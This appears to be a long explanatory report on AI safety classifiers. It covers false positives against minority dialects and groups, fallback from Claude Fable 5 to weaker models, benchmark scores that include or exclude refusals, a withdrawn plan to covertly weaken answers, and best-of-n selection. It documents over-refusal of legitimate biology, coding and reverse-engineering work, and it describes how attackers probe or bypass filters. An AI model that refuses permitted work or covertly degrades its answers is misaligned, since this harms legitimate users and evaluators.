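A person whose harmless request gets blocked usually wants to know which part caused the problem, but most classifiers can't identify it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on judging prompts, hidden reasoning and replies, and on quoting the passage that justified each judgment. The model that was best at quoting scored between 84% and 88% on the judgments, by a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms. It scored below 15% on the quotations, measured by word overlap with passages chosen by stronger models and human reviewers. Guard models are mostly trained to produce labels, so this may be fixable, but a message based on today's quotations would often point to the wrong words.

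Developers have a reason to keep refusals vague, since a precise explanation would help someone trying to get around the filter. As a result, harmless users have to reword their question without knowing what triggered the refusal, or give up. François and colleagues note that some commercial interfaces also withhold the probability scores needed to calculate how a classifier performs at different thresholds, so outside researchers can count its refusals but can't tell how many a different threshold would have avoided.

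## Whose text do filters block most often?

A safety classifier can flag one group's harmless text several times as often as another's, and its average false-positive rate doesn't show this. This most often affects people who write in a minority dialect or about a minority group.

### How a dialect or a name becomes a sign of harm

Most of these classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, describe two ways this goes wrong. First, paid annotators often don't know African American English (AAE) and mistake harmless sentences in it for abuse, so the classifier learns to treat the dialect itself as toxic. Second, a lot of abuse targets minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear in many toxic texts. Even if every label is correct, the classifier can learn to treat these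 words as signs of toxicity.

The second problem can be severe. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in HateXplain, a dataset of short online posts, annotators labelled as hateful 85% of the sentences containing certain neutral words for minorities. A classifier that labels text "hateful" whenever it contains such a word will do well on that dataset but badly on ordinary conversation.

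Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless messages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that messages mentioning some minority score half a point higher on average. The developer sets one threshold for everyone.

| Other harmless messages flagged | Harmless messages mentioning the minority flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 |

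A higher threshold therefore makes the two rates more unequal in relative terms.

### Steering GPT-2 away from toxic text

*Toxicity-guided decoding* uses a toxicity classifier, or a second language model, to steer text as the main model writes it. Xu and colleagues tested two such methods on GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model. *PPLM* repeatedly adjusts the model's activations so that the classifier rates the text as less toxic. *GeDi* combines the model's next-token probabilities with those of a second, smaller model, and a setting called ω controls the strength of the steering.

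They compared these with plain filtering, a form of best-of-10 that generated ten continuations and returned the one the toxicity classifier rated least toxic. A fourth method, *DAPT*, trained the model further on nontoxic comments, so it isn't a selection step. All four methods relied on Civil Comments, a set of online comments with toxicity labels.

The first measure was *perplexity*, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

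Without GeDi, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on White-Aligned ones. With very heavy GeDi steering, it was almost 400 times as high. The tweets came in pairs with equivalent content, so a difference in topic can't explain the gap. At GeDi's default setting, perplexity was close to infinite, so the main comparison used a value of ω one hundredth as large.

Perplexity couldn't measure the effect of plain filtering, because filtering doesn't change the next-token probabilities. So the researchers also had crowdworkers compare each method's continuations with unmodified GPT-2's, using the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts. All four methods made the text less toxic but usually lowered its quality. Quality fell more for AAE prompts on every measure, and the drop was largest for staying on topic. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for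 topicality half as often on AAE prompts as on White-Aligned ones.

Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample, and some of the loss probably occurred because the tools were trained on comments but applied to tweets. The result still matters for selection steps because best-of-10 showed the same pattern as the methods that interfere with the model more directly.

### Filtering the training data or the output

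Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, also found that reducing toxicity harmed text by and about minorities, but their clearest evidence comes from filtering training data. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web pages after removing those that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The strictest of three thresholds left 22% of the pages.

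Filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting every kind of text tested. Predictions worsened more for tweets in African American English than for White-Aligned tweets. They also worsened more for sentences about actresses than for sentences about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both almost equally well. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

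The output filter drew up to four continuations, stopped at the first one that a separate classifier scored as almost certainly nontoxic, and otherwise returned the least toxic of the four. By Perspective's scores, it was more effective than the data filters. With harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 outputs counted as toxic fell from 44% to 5% with the output filter and to 17% with the strictest data filter.

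A version of this output filter raised the *loss*, which is the logarithm of perplexity, by only 0.09 to 0.13 on sentences about each gender and ethnic group. That looks like good news, but Welbl and colleagues warn against reading it that way. They prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most

−(1/n) × ln ε

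Suppose a filter passes every text about male actors but only one in 20 about actresses, and the model draws a new text whenever one is blocked. If the model wrote about both equally often, only about 5% of the delivered texts would be about actresses. Yet the loss on a 100-token text about an actress would rise by at most 0.03 per token, so the small loss gaps are compatible with a fair output filter or a very biased one.

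The classifiers' own errors are easier to see. When Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model continue tweets, Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic for 72% of AAE tweets and 59% of White-Aligned ones. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and gave the two sets almost identical average toxicity scores, 0.11 and 0.10, though this is a different measure and the sample is small.

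### Moderation services and guard models

In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The table gives the percentage of harmless texts that each service flagged. Half of each dataset was hateful or toxic and half was harmless. ToxiGen, which is mostly machine-written, and SBIC both concentrate on hate expressed without slurs.

| Service | Civil Comments (50,000 texts) | HateXplain (14,000) | ToxiGen (7,800) | SBIC (33,000) |
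|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 | 44.2 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Google | 58.4 | 76.8 | 39.1 | 50.3 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 | 61.2 | 16.4 | 32.0 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 | 41.1 | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| Perspective | 3.3 | 42.3 | 1.2 | 21.8 |

Every service did worst on HateXplain, where words for minorities appear mostly in hateful posts. Differences between groups were sometimes larger than differences between services. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, 200 were harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it flagged at least 185 of the harmless texts.

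Such figures can't show whether the group's name itself causes the error, because harmless texts about one group may be harder to judge. So the team also swapped only the word for the group in a sentence, for example from a majority to a minority. "Gay" raised the score of harmless sentences by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people usually lowered it slightly. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased on this test.

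Filters that rely on names also let abuse through. Perspective had the fewest false positives on ToxiGen but missed 75% of the dataset's hateful texts. The services often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people, so the same filters that block some groups' text give others too little protection.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked at text closer to what people ask chatbots to write. They tested five systems on 543,859 short texts, mostly online comments, and 23,722 longer ones, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for teenagers. For each of nine groups, they divided the false-positive rate by the rate for the whole dataset. For services that return only scores, they used the typical score instead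 of the false-positive rate.

All the systems wrongly flagged texts about non-Christian religions unusually often, but majority groups were affected too. On the longer texts, a moderation prompt for Anthropic's Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of harmless texts about men, roughly three times its overall rate of 8%. For most of the systems, violence was the most common theme among the wrongly flagged summaries, so films about men may have been flagged because of their plots. Unlike the word-swap results, these ratios combine the effect of a group's name with that of the rest of the story.

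The kind of error also depended on the group. The systems tended to misclassify texts about disability as self-harm and texts about sexual orientation, whether gay or straight, as sexual content. A filter could, for example, block a novelist's scene about a character in a wheelchair because it wrongly flags the scene as a suicide risk.

Slurs that a community has reclaimed are even harder for filters to classify correctly. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and guard models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. Agreement with the majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs and was lowest for a slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use.

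That test was somewhat unfair to the filters, although that doesn't help a person whose reclaimed slur is blocked. WildGuard screens requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while a filter usually has only the text. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, also date from 2024.

Companies are now replacing older toxicity classifiers with language models. One of the older classifiers, Perspective API, will end service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective was the least biased of the five systems in the audit by Proebsting and colleagues, so the switch won't necessarily make filters fairer.

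### Languages other than English

These audits all used English text, so their error rates are weak evidence about other languages. Hartmann and colleagues note that earlier studies, including some on Hindi and Arabic, often found that moderation algorithms performed worse outside English. François and colleagues list the shortage of multilingual safety benchmarks among the field's significant gaps.

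A filter threshold tuned on English may have a different false-positive rate in Bengali. To estimate a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 1,500 harmless texts in Bengali. A rate of 0.1% with a margin of 0.05 points requires about 15,000. People who speak the language have to confirm that the texts are harmless.

### Better labels and more context

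The most direct remedy is to have people who know a dialect label texts written in it. Xu and colleagues warn that better annotation procedures can cost more. Better labeling also doesn't fix the problem of names that appear mainly in abusive texts. That requires adding harmless texts with those names to the training data.

OpenAI trained its moderation model partly on template sentences that put different groups' names in the same phrases. When Proebsting and colleagues tested the model on similar sentences, it made almost no excess errors for most groups. But it still wrongly flagged sentences about LGBT people at 3.6 times the overall rate, and it had problems with other groups on natural text. A classifier trained on templates can learn that a group's name is harmless in simple phrases without learning to interpret a story.

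Giving the filter more context could help it handle reclaimed words and people who quote abuse to answer it. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that information about the sender and the conversation improves moderation. However, the system may need to know someone's race or sexuality, which reduces their privacy, and an abuser can lie about both.

Explaining the policy in the prompt is easier but less reliable. Chance and Chang stated in the prompt of ShieldGemma, a Google guard model, that reclaimed language is allowed. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so part of the improvement came from the filter becoming more lenient toward both. Definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use made Llama 3 less accurate. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard couldn't use such instructions in the form tested.

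### Separate thresholds

A developer could also set a different threshold for each group or language. In the first example, where one group's scores are half a point too high, raising that group's threshold by half a point removes the inequality. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often ranked texts much better than their yes-or-no decisions suggested, a sign that poor thresholds cause many real errors.

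Separate thresholds are fairly practical for languages, which software can usually identify. They are riskier for dialects and identities, because the system has to guess who is writing or which group a text is about, and people who want to post abuse can imitate whatever style gets the more lenient threshold.

Even with perfect information, the developer must choose what to equalise between groups. Suppose 1% of messages about group A and 10% of messages about group B are harmful. Suppose also that the classifier separates harmful from harmless messages equally well for both groups, with average scores 2.9 standard deviations apart. The system can convert each score into an accurate probability of harm.

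| Rule | A: harmless blocked | A: harmful caught | B: harmless blocked | B: harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if harm is more than 50% likely | 0.12% | 45% | 1.4% | 76% |
| Same false-positive rate for both | 0.5% | 63% | 0.5% | 63% |

The first rule treats equally risky messages alike, but it is eleven times as likely to block a harmless message about B as one about A. The second rule equalises both error rates by blocking messages about A that are only 21% likely to be harmful and passing messages about B that are up to 74% likely to be harmful. It also catches less of the abuse about B, which may hurt the people it was supposed to treat more fairly.

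Equal false-positive rates don't guarantee equal detection if the classifier is worse at separating harmful from harmless text about one group. If the average scores of harmful and harmless messages about B are only 2 standard deviations apart, a false-positive rate of 0.5% catches 28% of the harmful ones. To catch 63%, as it does for A, the filter would have to block 4.7% of the harmless messages about B. The developer can't equalise both rates by changing thresholds without making the filter worse for A, so they need a classifier that works better on text about B.

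## What happens when a filter hands a request to a weaker model?

A fallback to a weaker model is meant to reduce the harm of wrongly flagging a request by still giving the person a useful answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is a well-documented example.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations because attackers could misuse its skills in hacking and biology. Fable 5 adds classifiers that make it safer for general use. According to Anthropic's launch post, they cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered it.

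### How the handover works

In Anthropic's apps, the switch is automatic. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. One flag can therefore affect many answers. If each request had an independent 1% chance of a flag and nobody switched back, Opus would give about 10% of the answers in a 20-request conversation, on average.

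Switching back doesn't always work, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger a classifier again. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so the flag may be caused by something the user never typed. Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flag pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to another model themselves.

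On the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model, a flagged request instead gets a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) add in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that developers must include the fallback in every call. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the built-in fallback keeps the text already sent and Opus writes the rest.

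### Blocking more than necessary

Anthropic set the classifiers to flag some requests that it knew were probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls this a *safety margin* and says it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A wide margin catches more harmful requests because a request has to look clearly safe to pass. It also limits the damage from minor *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around safeguards). A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter may unlock only harmless requests inside the margin, such as routine defensive security work.

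Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Compared with waiting, someone whose biology question went to Opus because of the wide margin lost little, since they would have been using Opus for everything during the delay. But an API customer who hadn't set up a fallback got no answer.

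A fallback also makes a wide margin easier to justify. If a needless fallback does a tenth as much damage as a needless refusal, a developer who would refuse any request more than 1% likely to be harmful should send the weaker model any request more than about 0.1% likely to be harmful, which means flagging many more harmless requests.

### How often requests fell back

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. That figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, and the rate varied greatly with the type of work.

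Before Fable 5 was released, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested it with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Other figures come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter *The Batch*. The units differ, so the rates in this table are only roughly comparable.

| Type of work | Share with a fallback or refusal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use, according to Anthropic | under 5% of sessions |
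| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 2% of tasks |
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks | about 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 9% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for AI agents) | about 35% of tasks |

Most of the fallbacks on Artificial Analysis's index came from scientific questions, which explains why there were so few on professional work. For Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens on the index. That isn't necessarily an improvement on 8% of tasks, because a task can count as a fallback even if the second model writes only a small part of the answer.

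### One model, several scores

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable's API refused many requests, especially about biology and cybersecurity, so the company let Opus 4.8 handle the refused requests. With this fallback, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 93.18%. *The Batch* reports that when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable dropped from second place to 94th.

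The difference of 37.6 points comes from questions that Fable refused and Opus got right, so Fable must have refused at least 38% of the questions. It answered 55.56% correctly itself, so it refused at most 44%. Opus got at least 85% of the refused questions right, so users of the combined system would have lost little on this test. The filter was broad, because the refused questions came from an exam and were not requests for help with a weapon.

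A score that includes fallback answers describes a system of two models and a filter. Let f be the share of tasks handed over, a the success rate on tasks that the stronger model finishes alone, and b the success rate on tasks handed over. Then

score with fallback = (1 − f) × a + f × b

score with handovers counted as failures = (1 − f) × a

The score with fallback can rise because the stronger or weaker model improves, or because the filter hands over fewer tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both scores for several benchmarks. The table also includes the two available for Fable 5.

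| Benchmark | Model | With fallback | Handovers or refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Vals Index | Fable 5.1 | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On SRE Bench, 195 of the 262 tasks involved a fallback. The percentages correspond to 60 successes, 28 of them without a fallback. Fable 5.1 therefore succeeded on 42% of the 67 tasks it finished alone, while the success rate on the other tasks was 16%. The 42% doesn't measure Fable 5.1's ability on the whole benchmark, because the filter may have handed over the harder tasks.

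The relevant score depends on which system a person uses or wants to study. App users get the system with fallback, while API customers who haven't set up a fallback get the one that refuses. A researcher studying the underlying model's abilities would need a score without the classifiers, but *The Batch* points out that this would describe a version the public can't use.

On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished itself, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that switched to Opus. Overall, Fable with fallback scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, so the filter appears to have widened the gap from 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. If 35% of tasks had switched, Fable's overall score should have been 21.0% rather than 22.0%, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and switches differently.

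A combined score can also obscure how much of a lead comes from the stronger model. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than seven points above Opus 4.8. If fallbacks counted as failures, the score would be between 44% and 53%, and at the lower end Fable 5 might lose its lead over Opus.

Evaluators who read only the answers can miss a switch and credit Fable with Opus's work, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded switches in a separate log. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record of each response, since the marker for a switch is missing when an earlier fallback has already moved the conversation to Opus.

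The UK's AI Security Institute offers fallback as an option in Inspect, its evaluation software. Inspect falls back only when a safety classifier blocks the exchange, so evaluators can still see when the model itself refuses.

### The safeguard users couldn't see

Anthropic also wanted to stop people from using Fable to develop frontier models, for example by building systems for large training runs or designing AI chips. The first version of the system card described a different safeguard for these requests, which would make Fable's answers less useful without telling the user.

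*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the passage, which lists three methods. The system could alter the prompt, use *steering vectors* to shift the model's activations in a chosen direction, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights. The last method changes the model, so it isn't a selection step, but the user still gets a worse answer in place of the usual one, much as they would with a hidden filter.

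Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical restriction could also stop people who ignored the terms.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, and that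 this would increase the imbalance of power.

Howard's objection applies equally to a visible restriction, but others objected to the secrecy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports concern that the safeguard would interfere with academic benchmarking. An evaluator can remove answers marked as coming from Opus, but not weakened answers that look like ordinary ones. Similarly, if Fable gives users bad advice about training a model, they can't tell whether it made a mistake or a safeguard made the answer worse.

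Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised. It would now visibly route flagged requests about frontier model development to Opus 4.8, as it already did with those about cybersecurity and biology. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction entirely.

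Willison also quotes Anthropic's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests, which allowed the company to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

If the switch to a weaker model is visible, an attacker can see whether each attempt has worked. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success, and can identify it because no notice appears. To prevent this, the developer has to flag more of the possible rewordings, which also means flagging some harmless requests that resemble them. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker gets an answer every time and has to work out which answers are any good.

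Developers can also make probing more expensive. In June, Anthropic didn't charge for the input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. By September, to disrupt coordinated attacks, it was charging for these blocks when they came from the biology, distillation or frontier development classifiers. It chose these three because they had the lowest false-positive rates, but people whose harmless requests are blocked now sometimes have to pay for them.

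Anthropic's argument for hidden safeguards is reasonable with respect to the number of false positives. After the reversal, a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. But each hidden false positive is worse for the person affected, who doesn't know to reword the request or try another model. People outside Anthropic also had no direct way to check the 0.03% estimate, because the safeguard didn't show which answers it had changed.

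### A stricter filter for code

Fable 5 became unavailable on 12 June because of US export controls, not false positives. The controls required Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. In response, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

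Blocking that technique may add little direct security. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. These models included Opus 4.8, which receives the flagged requests. Anthropic regarded the behavior as a borderline case inside the safety margin, so the new classifier mainly restored that margin.

Mercor, a company that tests models on professional tasks, measured Fable 5 before and after the change. Its software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, consists of integration tasks, which involve building and connecting systems, and observability tasks, which involve finding faults using data from running software. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt, as reported in Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

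| Test | June release | After the new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5 | 54.8 |
| Integration | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| Observability | 69.7 | 50.3 |
| APEX-Agents (professional services) | 43.6 | 43.3 |

Almost all of the loss was in debugging. Fable still outscored Opus 4.8, which solved 45.3% of APEX-SWE tasks, but it had lost about half of its original lead. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives a margin of error of 6.2 points for the June score, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the overall drop. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, although its published scores don't separate the tasks that switched to Opus from those that didn't.

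### A narrower filter for biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" the day after the release, the system switched to a weaker model. A day later, the same question got a normal answer.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten its definitions of harmless and restricted content, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, lab results or biology lessons. After the change, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5. The help page still lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for offensive cybersecurity requests.

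The update did much less for professional biologists. Anthropic continued to block work that could help with either medicine or weapons, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. LatchBio, which builds biology benchmarks, found that Fable 5.1 still refused a wide range of requests in September. On one benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. It refused nearly every task about dangerous pathogens and some about how genetic variants affect people's response to drugs. It never refused tasks about model organisms, such as zebrafish and mice.

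Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically once it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. The refusal rate also depended on the software used to run the model, so a biologist could get far more refusals than a colleague using the same model for the same tasks. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of tasks in a tool called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code.

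LatchBio recommends a fallback so that users don't lose their progress, but its tests show what the weaker model can get wrong. In one task, several tools gave different counts of deletions in a genome. Fable 5.1 counted only deletions that at least two tools found, while Opus 5 combined all the results and greatly overcounted. A biologist may not notice such an error in Opus's answer, whereas a refusal would make it clear that the work isn't finished. The label naming the model at least gives them a reason to check.

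Anthropic lets professionals verify who they are through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Verification helps because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, and a classifier can't distinguish them from the text alone. The program doesn't help people who haven't applied or don't qualify.

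### Complaints about reverse engineering

Users were still complaining about cybersecurity filters in November 2026. Reverse engineering means examining a finished product to work out how it operates, and people use it to repair old devices or remove advertising as well as to find weaknesses. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that Claude Code users got warnings and refusals when they tried to decompile software, a form of reverse engineering that turns a finished program back into readable code. One person claimed that OpenAI had banned their account after they used its coding tool, Codex, to examine Samsung televisions.

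These reports come from users, so they don't show how common the problem was. An OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, replied that Codex doesn't prohibit reverse engineering, that the blocks were largely accidental and that the company was fixing them. An account ban harms a legitimate user far more than a switch to a weaker model, because it also blocks requests that no filter would flag.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 also sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 does. Some users are choosing their own alternatives instead. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told IBTimes UK that overly cautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in hardware and other models. He had used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in his propane tank's gas monitor.

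## How do selection steps drift from what the model was trained for?

Developers usually finish training a model before they choose the selection steps around it, and they later replace the model, the scorer and the filters at different times. As a result, the text people receive can be far from what the model was trained to produce. Selection may repeat what training already did, or depend on variety that training removed.

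### Using the same reward twice

Running best-of-n with the same reward model used in training pushes the output toward high scores a second time, so it ends up further from the starting model than the usual best-of-n formula suggests.

Let π₀ be the starting model and π the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of weight τ. Then π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/τ) / Z, where r is the reward and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Let q be the distribution after best-of-n. Its KL divergence from the starting model is the average of ln(q/π₀) over answers drawn from q. Writing q/π₀ as (q/π) × (π/π₀) gives

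KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π) + E_q[r]/τ − ln Z

The same calculation for the trained model without selection gives KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[r]/τ − ln Z. Subtracting one from the other removes Z:

KL(q ‖ π₀) − KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π) + (E_q[r] − E_π[r])/τ

If no answers tie, the first term on the right is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The second is the gain in average reward divided by τ, so selection moves the output further when the penalty in training was weak.

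For example, suppose the starting model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training with τ = 0.5 raises the mean to 2 and leaves the spread unchanged.

| System | Average score | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16, no training | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| Training with τ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Training with τ = 0.5, then best-of-16 | 3.77 | 7.37 |
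| Training with τ ≈ 0.27, no selection | 3.77 | 7.09 |

Best-of-16 sampling increases KL divergence from the untrained model by 1.84 nats when applied to that model, but by 5.37 nats when applied to the trained one. Applying it to the trained model gives about the same result as training with half the KL penalty, which the developer had decided against.

An answer that the reward model overrates can become much more common. Suppose it scores 4 and the starting model gives it once in 100,000 replies. Training makes it about 400 times as likely, or one reply in 250. Best-of-16 then raises that to about one in 22. Without the training, best-of-16 would have raised it only to about one in 6,000.

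Selecting again with the same reward is a mistake according to the training objective. Any distribution other than the ideal one scores lower on that objective by τ times its KL divergence from the ideal. Best-of-16 therefore lowers the objective by 0.5 × 1.84 = 0.92, even though it raises the average reward by 1.77. A developer who thinks the penalty was right should return a single draw.

There are still reasons to select. Training in practice may stop well short of the ideal, and the developer may have set a high penalty to keep training stable. Best-of-n can then make up some of the difference. But the penalty may also have helped the model keep the abilities it had before reinforcement learning. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue this in *InfAlign* and prove it for a simplified class of models. We can't tell from KL divergence alone whether the extra 5.37 nats damage those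 abilities.

The same subtraction applies to other selection steps. The divergence from the starting model changes by the step's own KL divergence plus the change in average *training* reward divided by τ. In the example, selecting with a different scorer whose ratings correlate at 0.3 with the training reward adds 2.90 nats of divergence instead of 5.37. If the correlation is −0.3, selection adds only 0.78 nats, because it partly undoes what training did. A second reward model with different biases is therefore safer than reusing the first, provided it also measures quality.

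### Training for one answer, choosing among many

The model that does best with one attempt may not do best when the answer is selected from several. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two maths problems. One model always solves the first problem and never solves the second, so its success rate is 50% however many attempts it gets. Another has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. If a perfect checker picks out correct answers, the second model overtakes the first at seven attempts and reaches 81% at 16.

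Chen and colleagues found the same conflict when they used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train Meta's Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition maths problems. The model had to give its answer without any working. The table shows the share of 500 test problems that the model solved in at least one attempt, after each pass through the training data.

| Passes | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
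|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

A developer who measured single answers would have kept training after the first pass, while one who planned to draw 256 would have stopped there. The researchers attribute the fall in results at 256 attempts to overconfidence. The model gave more and more probability to its top answer, which was often wrong, so extra attempts mostly repeated the same mistake. They estimated that by late in the first pass, further training on the easiest problems was already making results at 256 attempts worse.

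Some of the successes at 4,000 attempts were probably lucky guesses, since the model did not write out its reasoning. When the models did, the conflict was much milder. Success with 64 attempts rose from 51.2% after one pass to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five.

The paper's remedy is to train for success within N attempts. If p is the model's probability for the correct answer, the new loss is

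−ln(1 − (1 − p)^N)

This loss provides almost no training signal on a problem once p is well above 1/N. With N = 256, the signal is 88% of its usual strength when p is 0.1%, but only 3% when p is 2%. On problems with written reasoning, training with N = 64 raised final success at 64 attempts from 60.9% to 64.3% but lowered single-answer accuracy from 9.9% to 7.8%. No single N was best for every number of attempts, so the developer has to know roughly how many answers the system will draw.

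### Why some prompts lose out

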